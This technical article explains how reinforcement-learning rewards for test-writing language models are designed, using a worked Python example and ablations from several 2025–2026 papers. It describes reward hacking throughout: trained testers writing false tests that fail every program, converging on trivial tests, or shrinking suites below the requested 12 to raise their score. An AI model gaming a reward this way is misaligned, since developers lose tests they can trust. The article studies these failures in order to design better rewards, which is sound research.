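# Rewarding Language Models for Writing Tests That Expose Bugs

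## Why not reward a tester for every failure it causes?

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with what it should be. Programmers write tests to find faults before users do, and language models now write many tests too. Researchers have begun to use reinforcement learning to train models to write tests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a procedure scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward. A computer can calculate the reward for a test by running it on one or more programs and recording which programs fail it.

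Since people write tests to expose faults, the simplest reward is the share of programs that a test makes fail. But a test that demands a wrong output makes correct programs fail along with faulty ones, so it can score higher than a test that finds a real fault. Software companies had a similar problem decades ago, when they ranked or paid human testers by the number of bugs they reported.

### Tests and the programs they judge

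A test consists of an input and the output that a program should give for it. Some tests instead check a property of the output, such as whether a returned list is in ascending order. A test suite is a set of tests for one task. Each task has a specification, usually a short English text describing what the program must do. A test is correct if every program that meets the specification passes it. The tester is the model that writes tests, and the coder is the model that writes solutions, though one model can do both.

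A candidate is a program, correct or faulty, used to run a generated test. A coder may write it, or someone may make it by planting a small error in a correct program. A reference solution is a program that the experimenters take to be correct. Many datasets of programming problems include one for each problem, and many also include ground-truth tests, which the experimenters use to decide whether a candidate is correct. The experimenters have to trust the dataset for both, because a reference solution can contain a fault and ground-truth tests can miss faults in a candidate.

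Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, require generated tests to have the right expected outputs and to catch programs that are only subtly wrong. A test can easily meet one requirement and not the other. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of three tests for one problem. One has a wrong expected output that a model can easily hallucinate, one is right but so simple that careless programs pass it, and one is right and harder to pass. They also explain that the job suits a model because working out the answer for one small input is often much easier than writing a program that works for all inputs.

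Developers use generated tests to choose between programs as well as to find bugs. In best-of-N selection, a coder writes N candidates and the developer keeps the one that passes the most tests. Wang and colleagues do this with 16 candidates and 16 generated tests per problem. Tests can also supply the reward for training the coder. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes two forms of that reward. The binary reward is 1 if a program passes every test for the problem and 0 otherwise, while the pass-rate reward is the fraction of tests it passes. A correct program that passes nine correct tests and fails one wrong test therefore earns 0.9 under the pass-rate reward but 0 under the binary reward.

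### From a reward to a changed model

Lee and colleagues train their tester with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), and Wang and colleagues use an objective of the same form. For each task, the model writes a group of answers, and running the code gives each answer *i* a reward *r*ᵢ. The answer's advantage is *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards), which is positive for rewards above the group's average and negative for rewards below it. The update makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in answers with a positive advantage more probable and those in answers with a negative advantage less probable. The objective limits how much one update can gain from shifting these probabilities. An older method, proximal policy optimization, usually needs a second network, about as large as the model, to estimate an answer's expected reward.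 GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation.

The formula compares rewards only within a group, so doubling every reward or adding the same bonus to every answer doesn't change the advantages. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group, whether the answers were all excellent or all worthless.

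The formula is the same whatever the reward measures. A computer can score a test on whether it is valid code, whether it runs without an error, how much of the program it exercises, or the failures it causes. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that rewarding one of these properties does not directly establish that another has improved. Researchers who want tests that find faults therefore have to ask how closely the property they reward is tied to finding faults.

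### Human testers and bug counts

Managers who judged human testers by the number of bugs they reported faced this problem. In *Don't Use Bug Counts to Measure Testers* (Software Testing & Quality Engineering, 1999), the testing consultant Cem Kaner wrote that a tester under pressure to find more bugs will probably report more, but the extra ones may be minor, similar to bugs already on file, or quibbles about design. Kaner had once assigned a talented tester to look only for defects serious enough to stop a release. That tester reported as few as four bugs a month, against perhaps 25 to 150 from the other eleven, yet in most weeks found one of the defects that delayed an unreliable product for six months. *The Darker Side of Metrics* (Hoffman, 2000) describes testers who raised their counts by reporting minor problems, variations on one defect and the results of very questionable tests.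 It also describes managers who lowered the ratings, and so the pay, of testers who found too little. In Microsoft's *Bugs, blogs, and surrogates*, a former test lead recalled a team in which nobody ever fell below the weekly minimum, because the testers looked for trivial bugs and saved a few to report in weeks when they found too few. These are practitioners' recollections, and nobody measured how the same testers would have worked without the count. Kaner and Hoffman had also discussed metrics at the same workshop, so their agreement is not quite independent.

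In April 2019 the open-source project curl, whose software transfers data over the internet, began paying outsiders who reported security flaws in it. About five and a half years later its founder, Daniel Stenberg, counted 477 reports, of which 73 described real vulnerabilities, 92 described ordinary bugs, and 311 (65.3%) described no bug. In 2025 the share of confirmed vulnerabilities fell below 5% as AI-written reports poured in, and the project stopped paying at the end of January 2026 (Stenberg, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, 2026). The payments had also brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over 100,000 dollars. It is hard to tell how many of the worthless reports were due to the payments. Stenberg suspected that the money was a big part of the explanation, but other projects that paid, among them Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no comparable rise. After the payments stopped,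 the number of reports fell at first, but by the time of *The pressure* (2026) it had grown to more than one a day, and their quality was much higher than before. Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) dates the near disappearance of invented reports to spring 2026. By then the project had changed its reporting platform twice and reporters had better AI tools, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the end of the payments.

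### How far the comparison holds

In both the human cases and the training of a tester, somebody wants important faults found but counts something easier to measure. According to Kaner and Bond (2004), in *Software Engineering Metrics*, a measurement causes distortion if it leads employees to make the numbers look better at the expense of the organisation's goals, and dysfunction if it leaves the organisation with less value than it would have had without the measurement. A reward for raw failures can cause dysfunction in a language model, since a tester that has learned to write false tests is less useful than it was before training. The human cases may even understate the danger. Hoffman believed that most people in the field were hard-working and well-intentioned, and a tester who takes pride in the work may still pursue an important bug when the count gives no reason to. Reinforcement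 learning supplies no such motive, and any good habits the model started with are safe only as long as the reward does not work against them.

The comparison fails because the two cases differ in how much work it takes to check a report. Each report to curl occupied three or four members of its security team for between half an hour and three hours apiece. The computer scientist Donald Knuth welcomed readers' reports of errors in his books for more than fifty years and insists on verifying everything himself. In *Moratorium*, Knuth (2026) announced that reports were arriving faster than he could read them, so he would look at none sent after November 25, 2026 until he had posted an updated list of errors for the book concerned. The vast majority of the recent reports he sampled repeated errors that other readers had already sent in.

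A generated test is different because a computer can run it. One machine can try a short test on a hundred small programs in a moment, count the failures, and flag two tests as possible repeats if they fail exactly the same programs. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* reports a similar contrast within one project. Proposed changes to curl's code have to pass about 200 automatic checks before anyone needs to spend time on them, and bad proposals had not become a problem the way bad vulnerability reports had. Vulnerability reports have since become somewhat more like tests, and Stenberg notes that they now often come with a working demonstration of the problem.

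A failing test, however, shows only that the test and the program are inconsistent, not which of them is wrong. Microsoft's *Larry's rules of software engineering #2* describes human testers and programmers fighting over this when managers tried to improve the bug count. The managers expect testers to file bogus bugs, so they count only those that programmers mark as fixed. The testers respond by looking for trivial bugs and contesting any verdict other than "fixed". In one exchange, the developer explains that a program is behaving as designed. The tester demands to see where the specification describes that behavior, then files a bug against the specification. The stricter count removed the reward for bugs that everyone agreed were bogus, but it gave testers a new reason to argue about what the program was supposed to do.

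### Five programs and four tests

A small task shows the effect of rewarding raw failures. A function receives a non-empty list of integers, *x*, and has to return the second-largest distinct value, or None if there isn't one. An empty list would be an illegal input because the specification rules it out. Five candidates attempt the task. In Python, `set(x)` removes duplicates, `sorted` puts values in ascending order, `[-2]` picks the second value from the end, and `[1]` picks the second from the start.

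| Program | Code | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | `s = sorted(set(x))`, then `s[-2] if len(s) > 1 else None` | Correct; the reference solution |
| B | `sorted(x)[-2]` | Faulty: counts duplicates, and crashes on a list of one element |
| C | `sorted(set(x))[-2]` | Faulty: crashes when the list has only one distinct value |
| D | `sorted(set(x))[1]` | Faulty: returns the second-smallest value, and crashes where C does |
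| E | `m = max(x)`, then the largest value unequal to `m`, or None | Correct, but written differently from A |

A tester that has seen only the specification writes four tests. T1, T2 and T4 are correct. T3 is wrong because the second-largest value of [1,2,3] is 2. A crash counts as a failure.

| Test | Input and expected output | A | B | C | D | E | Share failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
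| T1 | [1,2,3] gives 2 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0/5 |
| T2 | [5,5,3] gives 3 | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | 2/5 |
| T3 | [1,2,3] gives 3 (wrong) | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | 5/5 |
| T4 | [7] gives None | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass | 3/5 |

T1 is a trivial test because all three faulty programs pass it. T2 and T4 are discriminative because both correct programs pass them and some faulty ones fail. T4 is the best of the four, since it catches B, C and D without rejecting A or E. But a reward equal to the share of programs that fail the test ranks T3 first, because all five fail it. Writing T3 took no insight into the mistakes programmers make, since any false output that none of the five programs returned would have earned the same reward.

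GRPO updates the model according to this ranking. Suppose the four tests form one group, with rewards of 0, 0.4, 1 and 0.6. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.36, so the advantages are −1.39 for T1, −0.28 for T2, +1.39 for T3 and +0.28 for T4. The update makes T3, the wrong test, much more probable and T4, the best test, slightly more probable. It makes T2 less probable, although T2 finds two real faults and raises no false alarm. If the tester later writes a group containing only tests like T3, every reward is 1 and every advantage is zero, so the reward does nothing to correct it. A correct test in such a group would earn the lowest reward, and the update would make it less probable.

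The problem gets worse as the candidate programs improve. A correct program always passes a correct test, so a correct test's reward cannot exceed the share of candidates that are faulty, which is 3/5 here. If nine in ten candidates were correct, a correct test could earn at most 1/10, while an incorrect test like T3 could still earn 1.

How much harm T3 does later depends on how people use it. In best-of-N selection among these five programs, it does none, because all five fail it and their order doesn't change. (A test expecting 5 for [5,5,3] would do some harm, because B and D would pass it and the correct programs would fail.) T3 does far more harm as part of a binary reward for a coder. With only T1, T2 and T4, A and E get 1 and the other three get 0. With T3 added, all five get 0, so the coder can no longer learn from the difference between right and wrong programs.

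Running the tests only on programs known to be faulty is not enough, because T3 and T4 both score 3/3 on B, C and D. They differ on the correct programs, A and E, which pass T4 but fail T3. A useful reward therefore needs correct programs in the pool and has to treat their failures differently. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes an experiment with such a rule. The model is given one program and either declares it correct or offers a counterexample, an input on which the program supposedly goes wrong. Half of the 11,076 training prompts contain a correct program. A valid counterexample to a faulty program earns a reward, and any counterexample to a correct program earns nothing. Declaring a program correct always earns 0.3, even if the program is faulty, so a false alarm earns 0.3 less than declaring the program correct. Such a rule is needed even without bad training, because Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct,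 one of the models in the experiment, recognised only 71% of the correct programs as correct before any fine-tuning.

*LLM-Based Test Generation* states that a reward should improve fault detection while limiting the rejection of behaviour that the specification permits. This requires knowing which programs are correct, and the usual substitute for that knowledge is a reference solution. Running the four tests on A alone exposes T3.

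## How is a test scored when a correct solution is known?

With a reference solution, one can run a generated test on both that solution and other programs, then build a reward from the results. The earliest attempts to train test-writing models this way used less information.

### Form first, then agreement with the reference

Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*, rewarded tests for their form. Their technique is called reinforcement learning from static quality metrics (RLSQM), where "static" means that a checker reads the test without running it. They started with Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, which wrote 100 tests for each of 62,103 methods from 82 open-source projects. About 17% of the tests had syntax errors, 31% contained no assertion (the statement that compares a program's output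 with the expected one), and 37% never called the method under test.

RLSQM gives −1 to a test with a syntax error. Any other test scores 1 if it has a chosen property, such as containing an assertion or avoiding `if` statements, and 0 otherwise. To train for several properties at once, RLSQM adds the scores. A second model learns to predict these scores, and its predictions serve as the reward. In the best configuration, 99.6% of the trained model's tests had correct syntax. But RLSQM never runs the tests, so the reward doesn't measure whether the expected outputs are right. In the running example, T1 and T3 differ only in the expected output, so RLSQM would score them equally.

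*PyTester* (Takerngsaksiri, Charakorn and colleagues, 2024) runs the tests, but only on the reference solution. Its reward adds points for valid syntax, for passing on the reference, and for the share of the reference's lines that a passing test executes. It subtracts points for syntax errors, crashes and wrong outputs. T3 loses points because A fails it. T1, T2 and T4 all get full marks because A passes them and each executes every line of A. Since the reward doesn't use any faulty programs, it cannot measure whether a test would catch one, and the trivial T1 earns as much as T4, which catches three.

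### Breaking a program and knowing the right answer

*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, February 2025) describes a tension between finding an input on which a faulty program fails and predicting what a correct program would return for that input. Inputs that trigger errors tend to be unusual cases, for which a model is more likely to predict the wrong output. In the paper's example, a function has to return the next number that reads the same backwards, and a faulty version works only for multiples of 10. A test that expects 121 for the input 120 is correct but doesn't expose the fault, while one that expects 131 for 123 does.

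Attack rate and output accuracy measure the two abilities separately. The attack rate is the share of generated inputs on which the faulty program and the reference give different results. Output accuracy is the share of tests whose expected output matches the reference's. The attack rate does not depend on the model's predicted output, so T3 would not count as an attack on C, since A and C both return 2 for [1,2,3].

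The measurements used 170 problems, each with a faulty program that passes between 50% and 95% of its ground-truth tests. In one condition, the model wrote a test from the task description alone. In another, it also saw the faulty program and had to write a test that the program would fail. The last column shows how often a test did both things.

| Model | Condition | Attack rate | Output accuracy | Both |
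|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Description only | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Asked to break the program | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Asked to break it, after UTGen training | 42.0% | 58.0% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Description only | 25.3% | 47.3% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Asked to break the program | 52.0% | 48.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Asked to break it, after UTGen training | 56.1% | 59.2% | 34.7% |

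When the 7-billion-parameter model was asked to break the program, it found more revealing inputs but predicted their outputs so much less accurately that the share of useful tests barely rose. The 32-billion-parameter model doubled its attack rate with no loss of accuracy. Among larger models, GPT-4o became slightly more accurate when asked to break the program (57.3% to 60.4%), while DeepSeek-V3 became less accurate (63.5% to 58.0%). The trade-off between finding revealing inputs and predicting their outputs is therefore common in small models but does not appear in every larger one.

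UTGen is a supervised method that trains a model to write tests by imitating good examples. To make the examples, a language model introduces faults into a correct program and then proposes inputs. The researchers keep an input if the correct and faulty programs give different outputs for it, and they take the expected output from the correct program. A language model then writes reasoning that leads to that output, and the test-writing model learns to produce the reasoning and the test together.

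Later researchers gave several reasons for training models with a reward instead of by imitation. Many different tests can expose the same fault, and a reward based on running them can credit them all, whereas imitation favours those in the training set. Lee and colleagues add that good example tests are expensive to collect, while tasks paired with correct solutions are plentiful. A fixed set of faulty programs also limits how subtle the faults can get.

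### One test against one faulty program

In the formulas below, pass(*p*, *T*) is 1 if program *p* passes test *T* and 0 if it fails, *ref* is the reference solution, and *f* is a program known to be faulty. In all of them, a test counts as correct if the reference passes it. *LLM-Based Test Generation* calls this a practical proxy and points out that it assumes the reference meets the requirement.

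Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, show the tester a task and one faulty program and ask for one test. The reward has three parts:

`reward = w₁ · accuracy + w₂ · attack + w₃ · format`

`accuracy = pass(ref, T)`

`attack = pass(ref, T) · [1 − pass(f, T)]`

The score combines three equally weighted rewards, for accuracy, attack and format. A test earns the accuracy reward if its expected output is correct, and the attack reward if it also makes the faulty program fail. An answer earns the format reward if it puts the model's reasoning and its final test in separate marked sections.

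Suppose C is the faulty program, each part is worth one point, and all four tests have the required format. T4 earns 3 points because A passes it and C crashes on it. T1 and T2 earn 2 points each because their outputs are right but C passes them. T3 earns only the format point, even though C fails it. Without the condition on attack, T3 would have earned 2 points, the same as T1 and T2.

With these rewards, the GRPO advantages are +1.41 for T4, 0 for T1 and T2, and −1.41 for T3. Under the raw failure reward, T3 had the highest advantage. The format point doesn't affect the advantages because all four tests earn it.

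Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, use nearly the same ingredients one after the other. In their method, Test Cases Scaling (TCS), one model writes both solutions and tests. As a tester, it sees a task and a candidate and writes one test:

`stage 1 reward = pass(ref, T) · new(T)`

`stage 2 reward = pass(ref, T) · [1 − pass(f, T)] · new(T)`

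Here new(*T*) is 0 if the test copies one of the examples in the task description and 1 otherwise. A copied example is almost certainly correct, so without this factor the model could earn the stage 1 reward by copying. The factor blocks only exact copies, so a model that changed one number in an example and predicted the output correctly would still earn the reward.

Stage 1 is ATGEN's accuracy part, and stage 2 is its attack part. If C is the target and none of the tests is a copied example, T1, T2 and T4 earn 1 in stage 1 and T3 earns 0. In stage 2 only T4 earns anything, so the model can no longer earn a reward by writing trivial tests, which now score no better than wrong ones.

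A weak model would almost never earn the stage 2 reward, so Xu and colleagues do not start training there. When they tried this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rewards stayed near zero for a long time. GRPO makes the problem worse because it needs rewards that differ within a group. With the groups of 16 that TCS uses, only about 15% of groups will contain a success if each test has a 1% chance of earning the reward, compared with nearly all groups if the chance is 30%. TCS therefore moves to stage 2 once the reference solution passes about 75% of the generated tests, which took 200 training steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 40 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

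ATGEN addresses the same problem by rewarding accuracy and attack together throughout training, so a model that cannot yet break the faulty program still learns from getting outputs right. However, a trivial test earns two of the three points at every stage.

Xu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for caring about both properties. They consider best-of-N selection with *N* candidates, at least one of them correct, and *K* independently generated tests. Let *α* be the probability that the reference fails a generated test. Let *δ* be the probability that a test passes on the reference and fails on a given wrong candidate, taking the wrong candidate that is hardest to catch. If *δ* is greater than *α*, the probability of selecting a wrong candidate is at most

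`(N − 1) · exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2)`

Each extra test widens the expected lead of a correct candidate over a wrong one by at least *δ* − *α* passes. Stage 1 is meant to lower *α*, and stage 2 to raise *δ*. The bound is loose. With 16 candidates and 16 tests, the numbers used on one of the two benchmarks, it drops below 1 only if *δ* − *α* is more than about 0.58. It supports the choice of what to reward but guarantees little about selection at that scale.

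### A whole suite against many programs

UTRL, Lee and colleagues' method, rewards a suite instead of a single test. The tester gets only the task description and is prompted to write exactly 12 tests. The coder writes eight candidate programs for the same task. A candidate passes a test if it runs without an error, gives the expected output and finishes within 10 seconds, so a suite can also catch programs that are too slow.

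The first part of the reward is the share of candidates that the suite catches. UTRL discards every test that the reference fails, and counts a candidate as caught if it fails at least one of the remaining tests. For *n* candidates, each written *c*, the formula is

`discrimination = (1/n) · Σ_c [1 − Π_T pass(c, T)^pass(ref, T)]`

Π is the product over all tests in the suite. If the reference fails a test, the exponent is 0 and the factor is 1 (taking 0⁰ as 1), so the test has no effect. Otherwise, the factor is 1 if the candidate passes and 0 if it fails. One such failure makes the product 0 and the expression in brackets 1.

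Lee and colleagues evidently intended the formula above, but the first and second versions of their paper both print 1 − pass(*c*, *T*) in place of pass(*c*, *T*). Taken literally, the printed formula counts candidates that pass at least one remaining test. The paper's text instead describes the share that fail, and a worked figure gives a reward of 4/6 when four of six candidates fail at least one valid test.

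The difference is large in the running example. Suppose the coder has written the five programs A to E, and the suite consists of T1 to T4. UTRL discards T3 because A fails it. B, C and D fail T4, and A and E pass all the remaining tests, so the discrimination reward is 3/5, or 0.6. The printed formula would give 5/5 because all five programs pass T1, and it would give the maximum to any suite that included one very easy test.

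The second part of the reward concerns the tests themselves. For a suite of *N* tests it is

`validity = (number of tests the reference passes) / max(N, 12)`

`reward = 0.85 · discrimination + 0.15 · validity`

Validity is divided by at least 12, so a suite with one correct test earns only 1/12. If the denominator were *N*, a suite containing a single easy test would get full marks for validity. In the example, the reference passes three tests, so validity is 3/12 and the total reward is 0.85 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.5475.

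Deleting T3 would leave this total unchanged. In a suite of 12 tests or fewer, a tester that writes a wrong test loses only the chance to have written a right one instead. Beyond 12, each wrong test also lowers the suite's validity. A right but trivial test adds 0.15/12 = 0.0125 until there are 12 tests. With eight candidates, catching one more candidate adds 0.85/8, or about 0.106, 8.5 times as much.

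*Ockhamareto* (2026) uses a reward that is similar in form. It gives a weight of 0.2 to the share of tests that the reference solution passes and 0.8 to the share of mutants (copies of a program with a small planted change) that fail the test suite.

### Partial credit for a good input

ATGEN, TCS and UTRL give a test no credit for exposing a fault if its expected output is wrong, even if its input is useful. For example, a tester may correctly predict that the list [7] will crash C but give the expected output as 7 instead of None. This test has the same input as T4, and the reference could supply the right output.

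Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, use the reference in this way. Their tester sees a task and one candidate and writes a suite, of which five tests count. A computer runs each input on the reference. If the predicted output is wrong, the computer replaces it with the reference's output and keeps the corrected test. It throws out tests that crash the reference and tests that repeat an earlier one. The reward is then

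`reward = 0.5 · validity + 0.5 · difficulty`

`difficulty = 1 − (share of the remaining tests that the candidate passes)`

Validity is the share of the original tests that ran on the reference solution, did not repeat another test and predicted the right output. A test whose output had to be corrected lowers validity but can still add to difficulty. If all five inputs are usable and different, a test with the right output adds 0.2 to the reward when the candidate fails it and 0.1 when the candidate passes. A test with a wrong output adds 0.1 if the candidate fails the corrected version and nothing if it passes.

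The correction also stops a false test from getting credit for a failure. T3 expects 3 for [1,2,3], and the reference changes this to 2. In a suite that already contains T1, the corrected T3 is a repeat, so Code-A1's checking program drops it. With C as the candidate, T1 to T4 then have a validity of 3/4. C passes two of the three remaining tests, so the difficulty is 1/3 and the reward is about 0.54. (This treats the four tests as a complete suite.)

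Because validity and difficulty have equal weight, very different suites can earn the same reward. Five right tests that the candidate passes earn 0.5, and so do five wrong predictions on inputs that all break the candidate. A tester that writes the same successful test five times earns 0.6, because validity is 1/5 but the candidate fails the only test left after repeats are removed, so difficulty is 1. One successful test plus four different trivial ones also earns 0.6, so the rule against repeats lowers the reward but doesn't make a repeated test worse than a trivial one.

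The difficulty formula changes once Code-A1 has stored tests that earlier candidates failed. It becomes half of (*h* − *s* + 1), where *h* is the candidate's pass rate on the stored tests and *s* is its pass rate on the new ones. A candidate's *h* is the same whichever new suite the tester writes, so it cancels out when GRPO compares suites for that candidate. The only remaining effect is that a given change in *s* moves the reward half as much as before, while validity keeps its full weight.

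### How the choices affect learning

The table compares the rewards for the four tests. In the UTRL column, each test is a suite of its own, and A to E are the candidates.

| Test | Share of programs failing | ATGEN, target C | TCS stage 1 | TCS stage 2, target C | UTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (trivial) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.0125 |
| T2 (catches B and D) | 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.3525 |
| T3 (wrong) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
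| T4 (catches B, C and D) | 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5225 |

All the rewards based on the reference rank T3 last or tied for last. They differ most on T2, which catches two faulty programs but not C. Its advantage is −0.58 in stage 2 of TCS, the same as the wrong test's, and 0 in ATGEN. In UTRL it is +0.58, because UTRL also runs T2 on B and D.

Rewarding only tests that break a single target, C, is still reasonable in ATGEN and TCS, because the tester can read C's code before it writes the test. With B or D as the target, T2 would have earned the full reward. UTRL's tester has to write tests for faults it cannot see, and running its suite on several candidates gives a steadier measure of how well it has done so. This takes more computation: a suite of 12 tests needs 108 runs, 12 on the reference and 96 on the eight candidates, while an ATGEN test needs two.

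Rewarding a suite encourages the tester to cover different faults. In UTRL, a second test that catches only programs the suite has already caught does not increase discrimination. ATGEN and TCS score each test alone, so they cannot penalise a model for writing the same successful test repeatedly. On the other hand, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If T1, T3 and T4 appear in one successful suite, the update makes all three more probable, even though only T4 caught the faulty programs. With one test per answer, each test gets its own advantage.

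Xu and colleagues would have preferred to generate several tests at once, which is more efficient, but they could not find a reward they trusted. Rewarding the number of correct tests encourages a model to write many easy ones, while rewarding the percentage that are correct encourages it to write very few. UTRL uses a minimum denominator to avoid the second problem and Code-A1 uses a fixed number of tests, but neither removes the incentive to fill the remaining places with easy tests.

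What the tester can learn also depends on the programs its tests run on. ATGEN and stage 2 of TCS use only faulty programs, so there is always a fault to find. UTRL uses whatever programs the coder writes. If all eight candidates are correct, the discrimination reward is 0 for every suite of correct tests, and only the validity reward varies. Suppose two such suites form a group, one with 12 correct tests and one with 11. Their rewards are 0.15 and 0.1375, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns this small difference into advantages of +1 and −1. On tasks the coder has mastered, UTRL therefore trains the tester to write correct answers but does not reward it for harder tests.

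## What does the model write when part of the reward is missing?

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of the reward, train the model again and compare the results to find out what that part contributes. Most ablations of rewards for testers use models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and short, self-contained programming tasks, so their results may not hold for larger models.

### Tests that reject correct code

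Lee and colleagues trained UTRL's tester, a Qwen3-4B model, with and without the validity term. This term makes up 15% of the reward and depends on how many tests the reference solution passes. The reference solution failed more than half of the model's tests without the term and fewer than 35% with it.

UTRL discards wrong tests, so they earned nothing with or without the validity term, and removing the term only stopped them from lowering the reward. For example, with candidates A to E again, one suite could contain T4 and eleven wrong tests, and another T4 and eleven correct but trivial tests. Both catch three of the five programs, so without the validity term both receive a reward of 0.6. With the term, the suite with the wrong tests receives 0.5225 and the other receives 0.66.

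Without the validity term, a tester loses nothing by writing a wrong test, so it also has a reason to try inputs whose outputs it can hardly predict. If it guesses the output correctly, the test may catch another program. With eight candidates, the full reward adds 0.0125 for a trivial correct test and about 0.119 for a correct test that catches one more program, so guessing is still worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above roughly 10.5%. This may help explain why up to a third of the tests were still wrong. Lee and colleagues plotted only the number of tests and the share that were valid, so it is unclear whether the tester caught fewer faulty programs without the validity term.

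Wang and colleagues varied the weight on validity in Code-A1, using Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct and 9,688 hard programming questions. They scored the testers by multiplying test accuracy (the share of tests that are right) by the mutation score (the share of slightly altered programs that the tests make fail). The combined score was 7.14% (27.05% × 26.41%) with equal weights on validity and difficulty, and 3.94% with no weight on validity.

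| Tester (1.5 billion parameters) | Test accuracy | Mutation score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.29 | 22.30 | 3.63 |
| Trained only by imitation | 14.76 | 29.45 | 4.35 |
| Code-A1, equal weights | 27.05 | 26.41 | 7.14 |
| Code-A1, tester writes inputs only | 11.18 | 21.72 | 2.43 |

Wang and colleagues describe the combined score as the proportion of tests that are both valid and able to expose faults. This isn't strictly accurate, because the mutation score counts altered programs, not tests. The combined score is also a product, so it doesn't show which of its parts changed. For example, Code-A1 scores higher than imitation only because its test accuracy is higher, as its mutation score is lower.

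With no weight on validity, the expected output does not affect the reward, because Code-A1 corrects wrong outputs before it runs the tests. GRPO still applies the answer's advantage to every token, including those of the expected output, so the updates do not consistently favor correct outputs over wrong ones. Wang and colleagues report a sharp rise in policy entropy, which measures how random the model's choice of each token is. They conclude that the tester found difficult tests by chance instead of learning how to write them. They give no entropy values, and their conclusion is an interpretation of the unstable training and the low score.

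In another experiment, the tester wrote only inputs and the reference supplied all the outputs. Training moved towards difficult tests faster, but when the tester later had to write complete tests, its accuracy was 11.18%, down from 16.29% before training, because it had stopped predicting outputs during training. The coder trained alongside it did almost as well as before, averaging 56.59% on three benchmarks instead of 56.95%. Writing only inputs may therefore be good enough for training a coder when a reference is available, but it produces a poor tester for programs without one.

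In ATGEN, Li and colleagues tried a reward that gave separate credit for predicting the correct output and for finding an input that exposes the fault. The input received credit even if the predicted output was wrong. The table compares this reward with two that credit such an input only when the predicted output is correct.

| Reward | Output is right | Input exposes the fault | Test does both |
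|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy + any revealing input | 44.67% | 62.56% | 30.07% |
| Correct attack only | 67.72% | 47.53% | 29.74% |
| Accuracy + correct attack + format | 65.64% | 47.09% | 30.29% |

Giving credit for any revealing input produced more of them, but the tester predicted the right output for only about half (30.07 out of 62.56). The share of useful tests stayed at about 30% under all three rewards, while wrong tests rose to about 55 in every 100 under the looser reward, compared with 32 to 34 under the others. These extra wrong tests mostly waste computation if each test can be checked against a reference, but someone without a reference would have many more false alarms to deal with.

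### Tests that catch very little

Wang and colleagues also trained Code-A1 with all of the tester's reward based on validity and none on difficulty. Five different correct tests then earned the maximum reward whether or not the candidate code failed any of them. Hard inputs only added a risk of predicting the wrong output, so the tester did best by choosing easy ones. They report that the tester converged to trivial tests and that the coder's rewards became inflated because almost any code passed.

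A different group, Wang and colleagues, measured this weakness directly in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*. When they rewarded a test only for being passed by all correct programs, faulty programs passed correct tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under the full reward.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect on best-of-N selection. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model with only the first stage of TCS, which rewards correct tests, and another with both stages, which also reward exposing a fault. The two models solved contest problems about equally well on the first attempt (24.23% and 24.09%). The researchers then sampled 16 programs for each problem and selected one, first using the single test they treated as public and then adding the model's own tests. Adding these tests raised the success rate from 35.83% to 36.70% for the model trained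 only on correctness, and from 36.26% to 39.40% for the model trained in both stages. Correct tests that expose few faults improved selection, but by less than a third as much as tests from the model trained in both stages.

UTRL's tester made its tests easy in another way. Lee and colleagues removed the minimum of 12 from the denominator of the validity term, which made it the percentage of tests that were correct. The tester then began writing suites of very few tests, although the prompt still asked for exactly 12.

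Without the minimum, one easy correct test has a validity of 1, while a suite of 12 tests with eight correct has a validity of 8/12. The minimum lowers the single test's validity to 1/12, so the larger suite scores higher.

It is less clear why this was enough to change the tester's behaviour, since validity makes up only 15% of the total reward. If the weights stayed the same, replacing the suite of 12 with one correct test raised the reward by 0.15 × (1 − 8/12) = 0.05, while missing one of eight candidates lowered it by about 0.106. So the smaller suite received a higher reward only if it missed, on average, less than half a candidate more than the larger one. That may have been common, because the coder's programs at first passed only about a third of the ground-truth tests on average, and many would have failed even an easy test. When both suites caught the same programs, their rewards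 differed only in validity, and GRPO turned that small difference into a full-sized advantage.

Lee and colleagues call the remaining tests trivial, but this is their description rather than a measurement. Their published curves for this ablation show the collapse in the number of tests and how many were valid. They don't show how many faulty programs each test caught.

### Too few successes to learn from

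A reward can also be so hard to earn that the model almost never gets it. This happened when Xu and colleagues trained the smaller TCS model on the stage 2 reward from the start. They published the reward curve for this run but no measurements of the tests the model wrote. The experiment therefore shows that learning was slow at first, but not what the model would eventually have learned.

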